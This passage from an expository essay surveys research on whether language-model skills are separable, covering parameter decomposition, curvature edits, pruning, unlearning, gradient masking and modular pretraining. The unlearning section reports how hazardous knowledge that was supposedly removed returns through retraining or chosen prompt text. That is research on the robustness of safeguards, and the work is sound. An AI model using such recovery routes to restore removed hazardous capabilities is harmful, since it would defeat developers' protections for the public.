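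With thousands of pieces, nobody can test every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate each piece's importance for each token on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece rated 0 can be removed completely, while a piece rated 0.7 can be reduced by at most 30%. Earlier versions of the method tested random reductions within these limits, which can easily miss harmful combinations. The new version also searches for the permitted combination that changes the output most, then adjusts the pieces so that this combination changes it less.

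The researchers allowed up to 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 main weight matrices, and the decomposition used about 10,000. An average token needed 205 of these, or about 2%. Removing the rest raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces rated as unneeded must therefore do something useful together. For comparison, when an earlier attempt replaced just one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, GPT-4's loss rose to the level it had reached after about 10% of its training.

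Splitting seems to be much less of a problem with this method. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces over an eightfold range, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, not counting some very rarely used pieces. Transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, used nearly all their available features, however many they had. The stable count is good evidence that the pieces reflect something about the network and not just the method's settings.

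The results also support the suspicion that attention heads are the wrong units. Bushnaq and colleagues examined pieces in one attention layer and found none confined to a single head. Language models often have a head that attends mainly to the previous token, and this model has an obvious one, but a pair of pieces produced this behaviour in several heads at once. Each of the two was needed on more than 96% of tokens, and removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to those tokens. Other pieces were more concentrated, such as one that helps to detect phrases like "it is" and "there are", which was mostly in two heads. Removing a whole head, as in the experiments by Bair and colleagues, may therefore remove parts of several operations but not the whole of any.

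### How the model predicts "her"

After the words "The princess lost", the 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction even under the adversarial test. They found a circuit of 150 pieces with two main pathways.

One pathway starts at the word "princess". Pieces in the first layer respond to the word, and one of them is also active on female names and, for no obvious reason, in some scientific text. In the last layer, attention carries information from "princess" to the position of "lost", where another piece raises the probability of "her". Removing that piece changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts at "lost". Its pieces respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

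The circuit also relies on pieces that aren't specific to pronouns. One of the pieces that direct attention from "lost" back to "princess" is needed on almost every token, and it also appears in the circuit that closes the angle bracket in "< u , v >". That second circuit does have some specialised pieces. When the researchers removed two of its 158 pieces, the probability of the correct closing bracket fell from 55% to 5%. Other closing marks became more likely, so the model could still close a bracket but had largely lost the ability to choose the right kind.

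A less strict search, which only asks which pieces can produce "her" when all the others are absent, finds that six are enough for the princess sentence. With these six alone, the probability of "her" is 89.5%, higher than in the full model. But when the adversarial search partly restores some of the others, the probability falls below 0.05%. The model's pronoun skill apparently also depends on some of the other 144 pieces in the larger circuit to hold back competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits probably have the same problem, because few researchers test them this way. If so, abilities may often look more compact and separate than they are. Even the circuit of 150 is incomplete, since the adversarial search can lower its probability of "her" to 44.3%.

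A second analysis used the prompt "The prince lost", for which the model predicts "his". This circuit had 160 pieces. It shared 95 of the princess circuit's 150 pieces, at the same positions in the sentence, but the pieces that carry the information that a princess is female were not among them. The six most important pieces from the prince circuit predicted "his" even when the sentence was about a princess, which suggests that "his" is the default unless something counteracts it. The model therefore has one large shared mechanism and a few pieces that change the result, rather than separate modules for "his" and "her".

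### Sorting weights by curvature

Another way to divide the weights is by how many different inputs rely on them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this by measuring curvature, which describes how sharply a network's loss rises when its weights change. After training, a small change of size d in a given direction raises the loss by roughly

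½ × curvature × d²

A direction here is a combination of changes to many weights. The loss rises steeply along a direction with high curvature and barely changes along a flat one.

When a model has memorised a passage, the loss on that passage is very sensitive to weight changes in certain directions that hardly matter for other text. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each with its own direction, and the curvature in that direction is 50 for the passage itself and 0 for the other 999. The average curvature in that direction across all the passages is only 0.05. A direction with a curvature of 2 for every passage has an average 40 times higher. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore puts widely shared mechanisms at the top and narrow ones at the bottom.

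Calculating the curvature exactly is impossible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. For each weight matrix, they found the main patterns in the input activations and in the gradients on the output side. Pairing an input pattern with an output pattern gives a rank-one piece, and multiplying the strengths of the two patterns gives an estimate of its curvature. In three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

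| Kind of task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Questions that require recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Merullo and colleagues designed the edit to remove memorised text and chose the three layers for that purpose. As a side effect, the edit damaged mathematics and factual recall, especially recall of rare facts. Accuracy hardly changed on which band a singer leads or which city is a country's largest, but it fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives. This fits the explanation based on shared use, because a common fact is useful for more passages than a rare one.

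More surprisingly, the edit harmed mathematics but not logic. On a word problem about sheep, the edited model used exactly the same words as the original and correctly reached the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but added it up wrongly, giving 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, the model's mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms that little else uses. Logical reasoning and reading an answer from a supplied text would then depend mostly on widely shared mechanisms, which the edit left alone.

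This is evidence that some abilities are partly separable, but the parts don't match the usual names for skills. Benchmarks treat solving a word problem as one skill, yet the edit damaged one step of it and spared the others. The edit also separated arithmetic from logic, which Han and colleagues grouped together as formal reasoning, a category that looked fairly unified in the neuron experiments. The two results are compatible, since even tasks within that category had mostly different top neurons.

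The separation is only a single dissociation, since no matching edit harms logic and spares arithmetic. Deleting the shared directions would presumably damage arithmetic too. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next token, expressed as a number of equally likely options) from 19.0 to 22.8.

### Fractured and entangled representations

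Parameter decomposition assumes that a network has reasonably tidy parts to find. Kumar, Clune and colleagues doubt this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A network is fractured if it has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one operation, such as one way of adding for physics problems and another for calculus. It is entangled if operations that should be independent affect each other, for example when changing a person's hair colour in an image generator also changes the trees behind them.

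#### Two networks that draw the same skull

Their main evidence comes from very small networks, each of which draws a single picture. The network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that point's colour. Running it on every point produces the picture. Plotting one neuron's activation at every point also produces a picture, so researchers can see what each neuron contributes.

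Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. To make the second, they replaced the first network's weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to draw the skull. The two skulls look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network contains irregular patterns and shows no symmetry until the final layer.

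Changing a single weight in the evolved network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense. The trained network also looked disorganised when Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of neurons and random directions in the weights, so the choice of single neurons as units doesn't fully explain the disorder.

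The experiment proves that networks with very different internal structures can behave identically. The two skull networks give the same output for every possible input, so no benchmark could distinguish them. But the experiment doesn't show that large networks are structured like the trained skull network. A network that draws only one picture gains nothing from reusing its parts, whereas a language model has to handle a huge variety of text with a limited number of parameters. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many examples might cause a network to unify its mechanisms.

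#### Evidence from language models

For language models, their evidence is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence. This could be a sign of fracture, but a simpler explanation is that replacing every other word in a sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, and language models have a strong tendency to produce grammatical text.

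Kumar and colleagues also point to research finding that models do arithmetic with collections of rules, each of which works for a limited range of numbers, instead of one general method. This is more direct evidence of fracture, and it would help explain why Merullo and colleagues could damage arithmetic by deleting narrow directions.

Their hypothesis is hard to refute from behaviour alone. They argue that GPT-4's success at counting animals might mean that its mechanisms have become unified, or only that it has learned enough separate rules to cover the gaps. Parameter decomposition could in principle settle such a question by showing whether a model needs the same pieces to add pencils as to add chickens. The 67-million-parameter model gives mixed evidence. One pair of pieces handles attention to recent tokens in several heads and for unrelated tasks, which is the opposite of fracture.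 But two other pairs overlap, since both detect "it is" and one of them also detects "there is".

Experiments in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) count against the idea that gradient descent always produces disorder. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences produced by five independent hidden processes. Each token combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data showed how to separate them. Tracking one process takes two numbers, so tracking five separately takes ten. Treating every combination of their states as a single state takes 3⁵ − 1, or 242. Although the larger networks had room for either representation, the networks' activity settled into about ten dimensions, with separate dimensions for each process. When the processes were made slightly dependent on each other, the networks still began by separating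 them, even though this made their predictions worse.

These networks were clearly not entangled, but the processes were simple and independent by design. The experiment also measured how the networks represent information, not whether they perform one operation in several redundant ways.

Ordinary training can also produce tidier networks if an extra reward is added. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly became visibly more regular. A small transformer learning division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 numbers, typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve problems it hadn't seen. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also proposed the original hypothesis, have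 not yet tried this on language models. If it works there, how separable a model's abilities are may depend partly on how developers train it.

### How small the parts are

The components in these studies are far smaller than a skill. Predicting one pronoun after three words took 150 of them, and the connection from Tiger Woods to golf was separate from the one from golf to Tiger Woods. A skill such as translation would have to be a very large collection of components, and the collections for different skills would overlap.

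Nobody has yet shown that the pieces form natural groups at the level of skills. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces that the network tends to need together, but the number of groups depends on a setting that they did not tune carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis.

The network also uses some pieces far more often than others. In one attention layer of the 67-million-parameter model, the piece that attends to recent tokens is needed on 97% of tokens, while one that responds mainly to punctuation is needed on 16%. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons for an editing test because a few pieces elsewhere in the model are active almost exclusively on them. By rewriting the output pattern of one of these pieces, they made the model much more likely to complete emoticons as a surprised face. The edit had limited side effects, though conventional fine-tuning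 on 947 examples did better.

Together with the curvature results, this suggests that an ability is easier to isolate the more it depends on narrow pieces. Emoticons and memorised passages are among the easiest to isolate. Logical reasoning seems to be among the hardest, with mathematics somewhere in between. This ordering is tentative because the two sets of results come from models of very different sizes.

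These methods are also designed to find modular structure. Parameter decomposition rewards solutions in which each input needs few components, so a low number of components per input is partly a product of the method. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and say that a network without this property could not be divided into functional units.

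Several results could count against their assumption. An accurate copy of the model might need most of the pieces on most inputs, or the number of pieces in use might keep growing as more became available. The adversarial search might also always find supposedly unneeded pieces whose combined removal ruins the output. So far, the number of pieces in use has stayed stable, but removing the unneeded ones makes the model noticeably worse, and the adversarial results are mixed. The KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions had broken down completely.

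Bushnaq and colleagues would not expect any decomposition to survive an unlimited search, because nearly irrelevant pieces still contribute a little noise, and a long enough search can make that noise add up. They think better training could make the pieces much more robust. If the predictions still collapsed this easily after better training, the most likely explanation would be that much of what the network does cannot be divided into separate pieces.

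## Attempts to extract or delete one capability

If a network's skills were separate parts, a developer could delete one without affecting the rest, or extract one and discard the rest. Trying this doesn't require a complete map of the network. It is also a stricter test than the removal experiments, because a deleted skill has to stay deleted when someone trains the model further.

### Keeping one skill and losing another

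Michaud and colleagues first tried this on small networks that had learned the compositional parity task. Each network learned two families of tasks, A and B, that depended on different input bits. Each family had three simple parities and a composite that combined them. They tried to keep family A's composite and remove family B's.

Researchers removed neurons in order of their ablation scores for composite A, starting with those that mattered least. Accuracy on composite A soon fell, but 1,000 more training steps on that task could restore it even after heavier pruning. That is too little training to learn the composite from scratch, so the pruned networks must have kept some of the mechanism.

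Next, Michaud and colleagues pruned as far as they could while still being able to retrain composite A to 98% accuracy. If the two composites used different neurons, this should have destroyed composite B. But in many networks, a little training also restored some accuracy on B. Some neurons had high scores for most of the tasks in both families. They call the tasks entangled, and note that ordinary training does not favor keeping unrelated circuits in different neurons.

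The amount of entanglement varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In some of them, pruning for composite A destroyed composite B beyond recovery. So whether two skills can be separated can depend on chance as well as on the skills themselves, even with the same tasks and architecture.

Michaud and colleagues could also make the networks easier to cut, by training them further on composite A with a penalty called group lasso:

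penalty = λ × the sum over neurons of √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Here the w's are one neuron's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum. If training shrinks them to 0.3 and 0.4, the neuron still adds 0.5, so removing it entirely would still lower the penalty. A penalty on the squares alone would fall from 25 to 0.25, and removing the neuron would then lower it by almost nothing. Group lasso therefore tends to push whole neurons to zero unless the task needs them.

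After 10,000 steps with this penalty, Michaud and colleagues could prune the network further than before, and they could not recover composite B at any level of pruning. But the penalty reorganised the network, so this result doesn't show that the two skills were separate beforehand.

### Pruning a language model for Python

They then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, into a specialist in Python code. They removed neurons and also dimensions of the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. They estimated each part's importance with the same linear approximation that attribution patching uses. Pruning quickly made the model worse at Python, but further training on Python restored its performance.

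For comparison, they also pruned parts at random. With half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions gone, the randomly pruned model was worse at first than the one pruned by importance. After 5,365 training steps, however, its loss was 1.301, and the model pruned by importance had returned to the original's loss of about 1.3. If Llama had a distinct set of Python neurons, losing half of them at random should have done lasting damage.

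I would not put too much weight on this comparison — the importance estimates were poor for some of the parts.

The estimates correlated fairly well with the true effect of removal for neurons (0.80) but hardly at all for residual dimensions (0.05), so pruning those dimensions by estimated importance was close to pruning at random. Thousands of steps of training on Python may also have rebuilt the skill in the remaining parts. That would reconcile the result with the severe immediate damage that Bair and colleagues saw when they removed the mathematics heads they had found.

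Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning strategy was simple and that a better one might preserve some skills while removing others. They also say that they did not carefully tune the settings of the language-model experiments, and that they tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether Llama lost other knowledge, such as Roman history. Pruning did work as a way to make a small Python model. For the same amount of data, it worked better than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But this kind of extraction can work even if the skill has no specific location in the network.

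### Unlearning and relearning

Developers have a stronger motive to delete capabilities than to extract them, since people could use some knowledge to cause harm. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Most methods train the model further to make it worse on a "forget set" of examples while keeping its performance steady on a "retain set". *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines unlearning as successful if the model then behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set.

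Wrong answers alone don't show that a capability has been deleted, because a model can keep knowledge and suppress it. The more important test is how quickly the capability returns with retraining. Retraining should be faster if the model only has to stop suppressing the knowledge than if it has to learn it from scratch.

The retraining test is most informative when the retraining data don't include the facts being tested. Suppose a model has unlearned 100 unrelated facts, and retraining on 20 of them brings back most of the other 80. The 20 facts contain no information about the rest, so the model must have kept the ones that came back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes this kind of recovery and attributes it to neurons that learn to suppress the target knowledge during unlearning instead of removing it.

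Knowledge can also come back by accident. *BLUR* (2025) reports retraining unlearned models on harmless texts, ranging from general college biology to "lorem ipsum" filler. All of the texts partly reversed the unlearning, and those closer to the deleted material reversed it more. Filler text contains no biology, so this is good evidence that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. A survey, *SoK* (2025), reaches the same conclusion about current methods. In one study it covers, researchers recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge just by adding specially chosen text to the prompt.

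More recent methods hide knowledge better but are still vulnerable to retraining. In one test in *BLADE* (2026), the new method had a leakage score of 0.01, while seven others scored between 0.6 and 1.8. A single pass of retraining on the forget set, the data the model was meant to forget, still worsened the method's performance. But this retraining supplies the deleted facts, so the model could have learned some of the recovered knowledge anew.

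#### Damage to related knowledge

Unlearning also tends to remove too much. Removing knowledge of virology, for example, might make a model worse at questions about allergies. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for removing hazardous biology from Llama3-8B-Instruct, using about 353,000 questions at varying distances in meaning from the target. All eight lowered accuracy more on topics close to the target than on distant ones.

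*PreUnlearn* (2026) also reports that damage declined with distance from the deleted material, for every combination of model and method tested. Knowledge in the same domain was damaged most, but deleting some domains did wider damage than deleting others. With one method, the most damaging of 100 forget sets did 2.15 times as much damage as the least damaging.

This pattern of damage may reflect the unlearning method as well as which topics share parts of the network. Rinberg and colleagues found nearly identical patterns in three other models and concluded that the damage depends more on the method than on the model. A crude method could harm neighbouring topics even if a more precise one would spare them.

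### Choosing where knowledge goes

Because removing knowledge after training works poorly, some researchers decide before training where the knowledge will go. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which controls which parameters each training example can change. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking and used it to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia.

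In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. On articles labelled as biology, the whole network made the predictions, but training changed only the reserved parts. On a sample of articles labelled as other subjects, they switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the network learned to predict without them. They trained the whole network as usual on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

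Data filtering, an alternative to gradient masking, leaves the unwanted text out of training. But labels are never perfect, and a filtered model learns from whatever the filter misses. Gradient masking works better with imperfect labels because of an effect called absorption. Once the parts of the network reserved for biology are good at it, unlabelled text about biology mostly changes those parts too.

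Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled. After removal, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

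For the Wikipedia model, they compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expressed the damage to other knowledge as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

| Method | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
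|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Gradient masking | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more general text. On biology, the penalty was 99% for gradient masking and 95% to 96% for the filters. Gradient masking resists retraining about as well as never showing the model the labelled articles, whereas a model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method, relearned biology in only 50 steps.

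Some of that resistance could come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. To check, the researchers retrained filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was similar to the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long as the weakly filtered one to relearn biology. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that masking had erased some of the knowledge only superficially.

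The 7% penalty for the weak filter is a baseline for judging the damage from unlearning. That model had no biology knowledge to delete, yet it was worse at related subjects, because biology articles help a model learn medicine and chemistry. Even a perfect deletion, one that matched a model that never saw the data, would therefore reduce performance on related subjects. The 38% penalty for gradient masking is much larger, probably because much of the medicine and chemistry knowledge ended up in the reserved parts.

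Isolation also made biology harder to learn. The masked model already had an 85% penalty on biology before the researchers removed anything, so they were deleting a skill it had barely acquired. When they reserved more neurons and let biology text change some shared parameters, the penalty was 30% before removal and 88% after, so the deletion was somewhat less complete. A model seems to need shared parameters to become good at biology, but using them more seems to make biology harder to remove cleanly.

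#### Removable modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the idea up to models with 5 billion parameters. They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from a domain always trained that domain's module but only sometimes updated the shared core. A developer could then switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else.

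With a module off, the model was about as weak in that domain as one trained on filtered data, and its ability was about as hard to restore with brief retraining. The gap between models with and without the domain's data widened with size, perhaps because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text. When half the training data had no labels, the modules removed knowledge much better than filtering did. With the modules removed, the model's loss in the domain matched that of an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

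The modules also worked together. With all four switched on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four active. By contrast, small add-ons trained separately after the main training interfered with one another when the researchers combined them. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing separable skills, but the modules hold specialist knowledge, and all of them depend on the same core for language and general reasoning. Roland and colleagues warn that if an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

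### Experts for kinds of thinking

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025; ICLR conference, 2026), AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues tried to separate kinds of thinking instead of subjects. They copied every layer of a trained language model four times to make experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A small network called a router sends each token to one expert in each layer.

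The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples, in which GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to one of the four. They then trained only the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained everything together on 939,000 examples without these labels. The experts largely stayed specialised through this last stage, although nothing in it required them to.

Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark, so even though training had imposed separate roles, all the tasks still relied on one part, much like the universal attention heads in ordinary models. Some puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard depended on several experts at once. The specialised models performed as well as or better than comparable models without the imposed roles, but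 AlKhamissi and colleagues have not tested the approach on base models with more than 3 billion parameters.

### Found and imposed modularity

These models show that training can create separable parts, such as a removable virology module, but not that ordinary networks already have them. The domain neurons that Han and colleagues mapped are evidence of modularity in ordinary networks, because nobody had trained the models they studied to divide up their work.

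*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) compared two models with the same architecture, trained on the same trillion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. These models had 128 experts, with eight active at a time. In one model, the router could pick any experts for each token. In the other, called EMO, all the tokens in a document had to share a limited pool of experts. Neither model received topic labels for the documents.

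Wang and colleagues then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as mathematics or history. With a quarter of the experts left, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points and EMO's by about 1. With an eighth left, the losses were about 15 and 3 points. The ordinary model's experts had mostly specialised in things like prepositions and punctuation, which every subject needs, while EMO's had specialised in topics such as health and US politics. A more sophisticated way of choosing experts did not prevent the ordinary model's losses, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn modularity during training.

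With all its experts in use, EMO scored up to two points lower than the ordinary model on four of five sets of benchmarks and slightly higher on the fifth. Each subject is therefore spread across an ordinary model's experts largely because of how developers train the model, not because the subject requires it.

Wang and colleagues also took a group of 32 experts out of EMO, trained it further separately, and put it back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the 32 experts had on their own.

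## What remains of the weakest-link argument

The weakest-link argument combines two claims. The first is that the task has a weakest link, a step that fails much more often than the others. The second is that the model lacks a detachable skill, one that could be added to improve that step without changing anything else. Most of the evidence against the toolbox picture is evidence against detachable skills, but a task can have a weakest link even if the model has no such skills.

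### One weak step, two explanations

Suppose a job has five steps. A model succeeds at each of the first four 95% of the time and at the fifth only 10% of the time. If failures are independent and any failure ruins the job, the model completes 0.95⁴ × 0.10, or 8%, of its jobs. If a developer raises the success rate of the fifth step alone to 95%, the completion rate rises to 77%.

Suppose that a single shared ability governs all five steps. We can measure improvement in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Adding one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a step's success rate from 95% to 98%, or from 10% to 23%. If the shared ability raises every step by one unit at a time, the completion rate goes from 8% to 21%, then 44%, then 68%.

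The fifth step is just as much the weakest link in this case. For a small improvement, each step contributes to the relative gain in proportion to its failure rate. The fifth step fails 90% of the time, and the failure rates of the other four add up to 20%, so about 82% of the initial gain comes from the fifth step. The bottleneck depends only on the job and the steps' success rates, not on how the network produces those rates.

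The table compares the shared ability with a detachable fifth skill that improves at the same gradual pace.

| Units of improvement | Fifth step | Jobs finished, only the fifth step improves | Jobs finished, every step improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 23% | 19% | 21% |
| 2 | 45% | 37% | 44% |
| 3 | 69% | 56% | 68% |

The last two columns are too similar for this job alone to show which explanation is right, but other jobs are more informative. Suppose a second job has five steps and the model succeeds at each step half the time, so it finishes the job 3% of the time. If the shared ability improves by one, two or three units, that rate rises to 21%, 53% or 78%. If only the first job's fifth skill improves, and the second job doesn't use that skill, the rate stays at 3%.

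A forecaster should therefore look for different warning signs in each case. If the fifth skill is detachable and arrives all at once, the completion rate gives no warning, because it stays at 8% until the day it reaches 77%. Testing the steps separately does give warning, because a forecaster who sees the other four succeeding 95% of the time can calculate how much fixing the fifth would raise the completion rate. If a shared ability is improving, there should be intermediate models that finish 21% or 44% of the jobs, and scores on other jobs should be rising too. The completion rate could still jump sharply between two releases if the newer model is three units better.

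The value of targeted practice also depends on whether the weak step uses a detachable skill. If it does, almost no other work is worth doing, since perfecting the other four steps would raise the completion rate only from 8% to 10%. If the step relies on a shared ability, practicing it helps only as much as it improves that ability, and other practice may improve it more. Targeted practice can also interfere with the other steps. If it raised the fifth step to 95% but lowered the other four to 80%, the model would finish 39% of its jobs, about half as many as it would if the other four were unchanged.

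There is also an economic reason to doubt that a weak step will stay weak until it suddenly becomes cheap to fix, if fixing it would be valuable. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money, because the better guns would also have a far higher price. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. If it is right, benchmark scores could still jump when a developer fixes a bottleneck, but the economic effect would be smoother.

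Current models still fall short at whole jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. As with the ten-step job, the cause could be one weak step in each task or moderate unreliability at every step.

### Three ways one piece could still matter

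Even in a network with entangled abilities, a single missing piece could hold back many of them. That piece might be a prerequisite, like the simple parities that networks had to learn before the composite one. In that case, practice on the weak step would help little, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the model could not learn it. Once the model had the prerequisite, every skill that builds on it would become easier to learn. The gains would spread more widely than the toolbox picture predicts, but they would only appear with further training.

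A second possibility is a fault in a part that everything uses, such as the universal attention heads. Suppose a job has five steps, and each step needs its own skill, which works 99% of the time, and a shared process for keeping track of the goal, which works 60% of the time. The model succeeds at each step 59% of the time and finishes 7% of its jobs. If the shared process improves to 99%, the model finishes 90%. All five steps were equally unreliable, so the job had no weakest link, yet repairing one part of the model produces an even larger jump than in the earlier example. Anyone who looked only at the steps would see a general weakness. The removal experiments show that networks have shared parts of this kind, but not that any current model has a faulty one.

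The missing piece could also be outside the network's weights, like the email access GPT-4.1 lacked when it updated the Cochrane reviews. Such pieces are detachable because engineers can add them without retraining the model. They may account for many of the best examples of sudden improvement, including part of the record on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

### Ten abilities and an engine

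*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed recent use of the weakest-link argument. It sets the bar for AGI at the range and level of mental ability that a well-educated adult has. To measure this, it divides cognition into ten abilities and scores each out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
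| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". They think the biggest bottleneck is probably long-term memory storage, which is essentially the continual learning that Patel also treats as missing. They suggest that a module could provide this memory by continually adjusting the model's weights.

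Memory storage is a good candidate for a missing component, because developers normally freeze a model's weights after training. But a module that kept changing the weights could cause catastrophic forgetting, so adding memory might disturb other abilities.

The table also shows that abilities can improve at different rates, since three of the ten did not change while mathematics and reasoning rose sharply. However, at least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from tests involving images or sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not process. Those gains depended on new input and output channels, so they are weak evidence about how abilities divide inside a network.

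#### Abilities borrowed from people

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis of human test scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that because the list existed before anyone tested the models, a developer can't pass by choosing the areas in which its model happens to do well. The paper also notes that the test adaptations and the weight of each ability were chosen later, specifically for AI.

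The list of ten abilities comes from a theory of human abilities. This is a problem if the abilities are supposed to be components of a model, because models may not differ from one another in the ways that people do. Categories from the same theory did not fit the scores that Ilić and Gignac analysed.

The number of abilities also depends on the version of the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes an earlier list of sixteen human abilities, six of which Hendrycks and colleagues left out as physical or sensory. In that list, long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also combined them and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have 2 points out of 10 for long-term memory, and the most striking zero in the table would be gone even though its memory would be no better.

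Hendrycks and colleagues call the abilities "deeply interdependent" and note, for example, that advanced mathematics also requires on-the-spot reasoning. This interdependence makes a low score harder to interpret, because a model could fail a mathematics test through weak reasoning. The scores describe performance on groups of human tests, and the engine analogy adds the assumption that each group corresponds to a part of the model.

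The list is more useful as a description of tasks. People designed most jobs for people, so a job is likely to require whatever people can normally do, such as remembering yesterday's meeting. A model that can't remember the meeting may fail at the job whether or not memory corresponds to a separate part of the network.

#### Adding up the scores

Adding up the ten scores seems odd if a model is only as good as its weakest component. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding them treats the abilities as independent and lets strength in one make up for the complete absence of another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions could be generally intelligent, however many points it earned for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a model with a total of 90% and no memory storage would be severely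 limited, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

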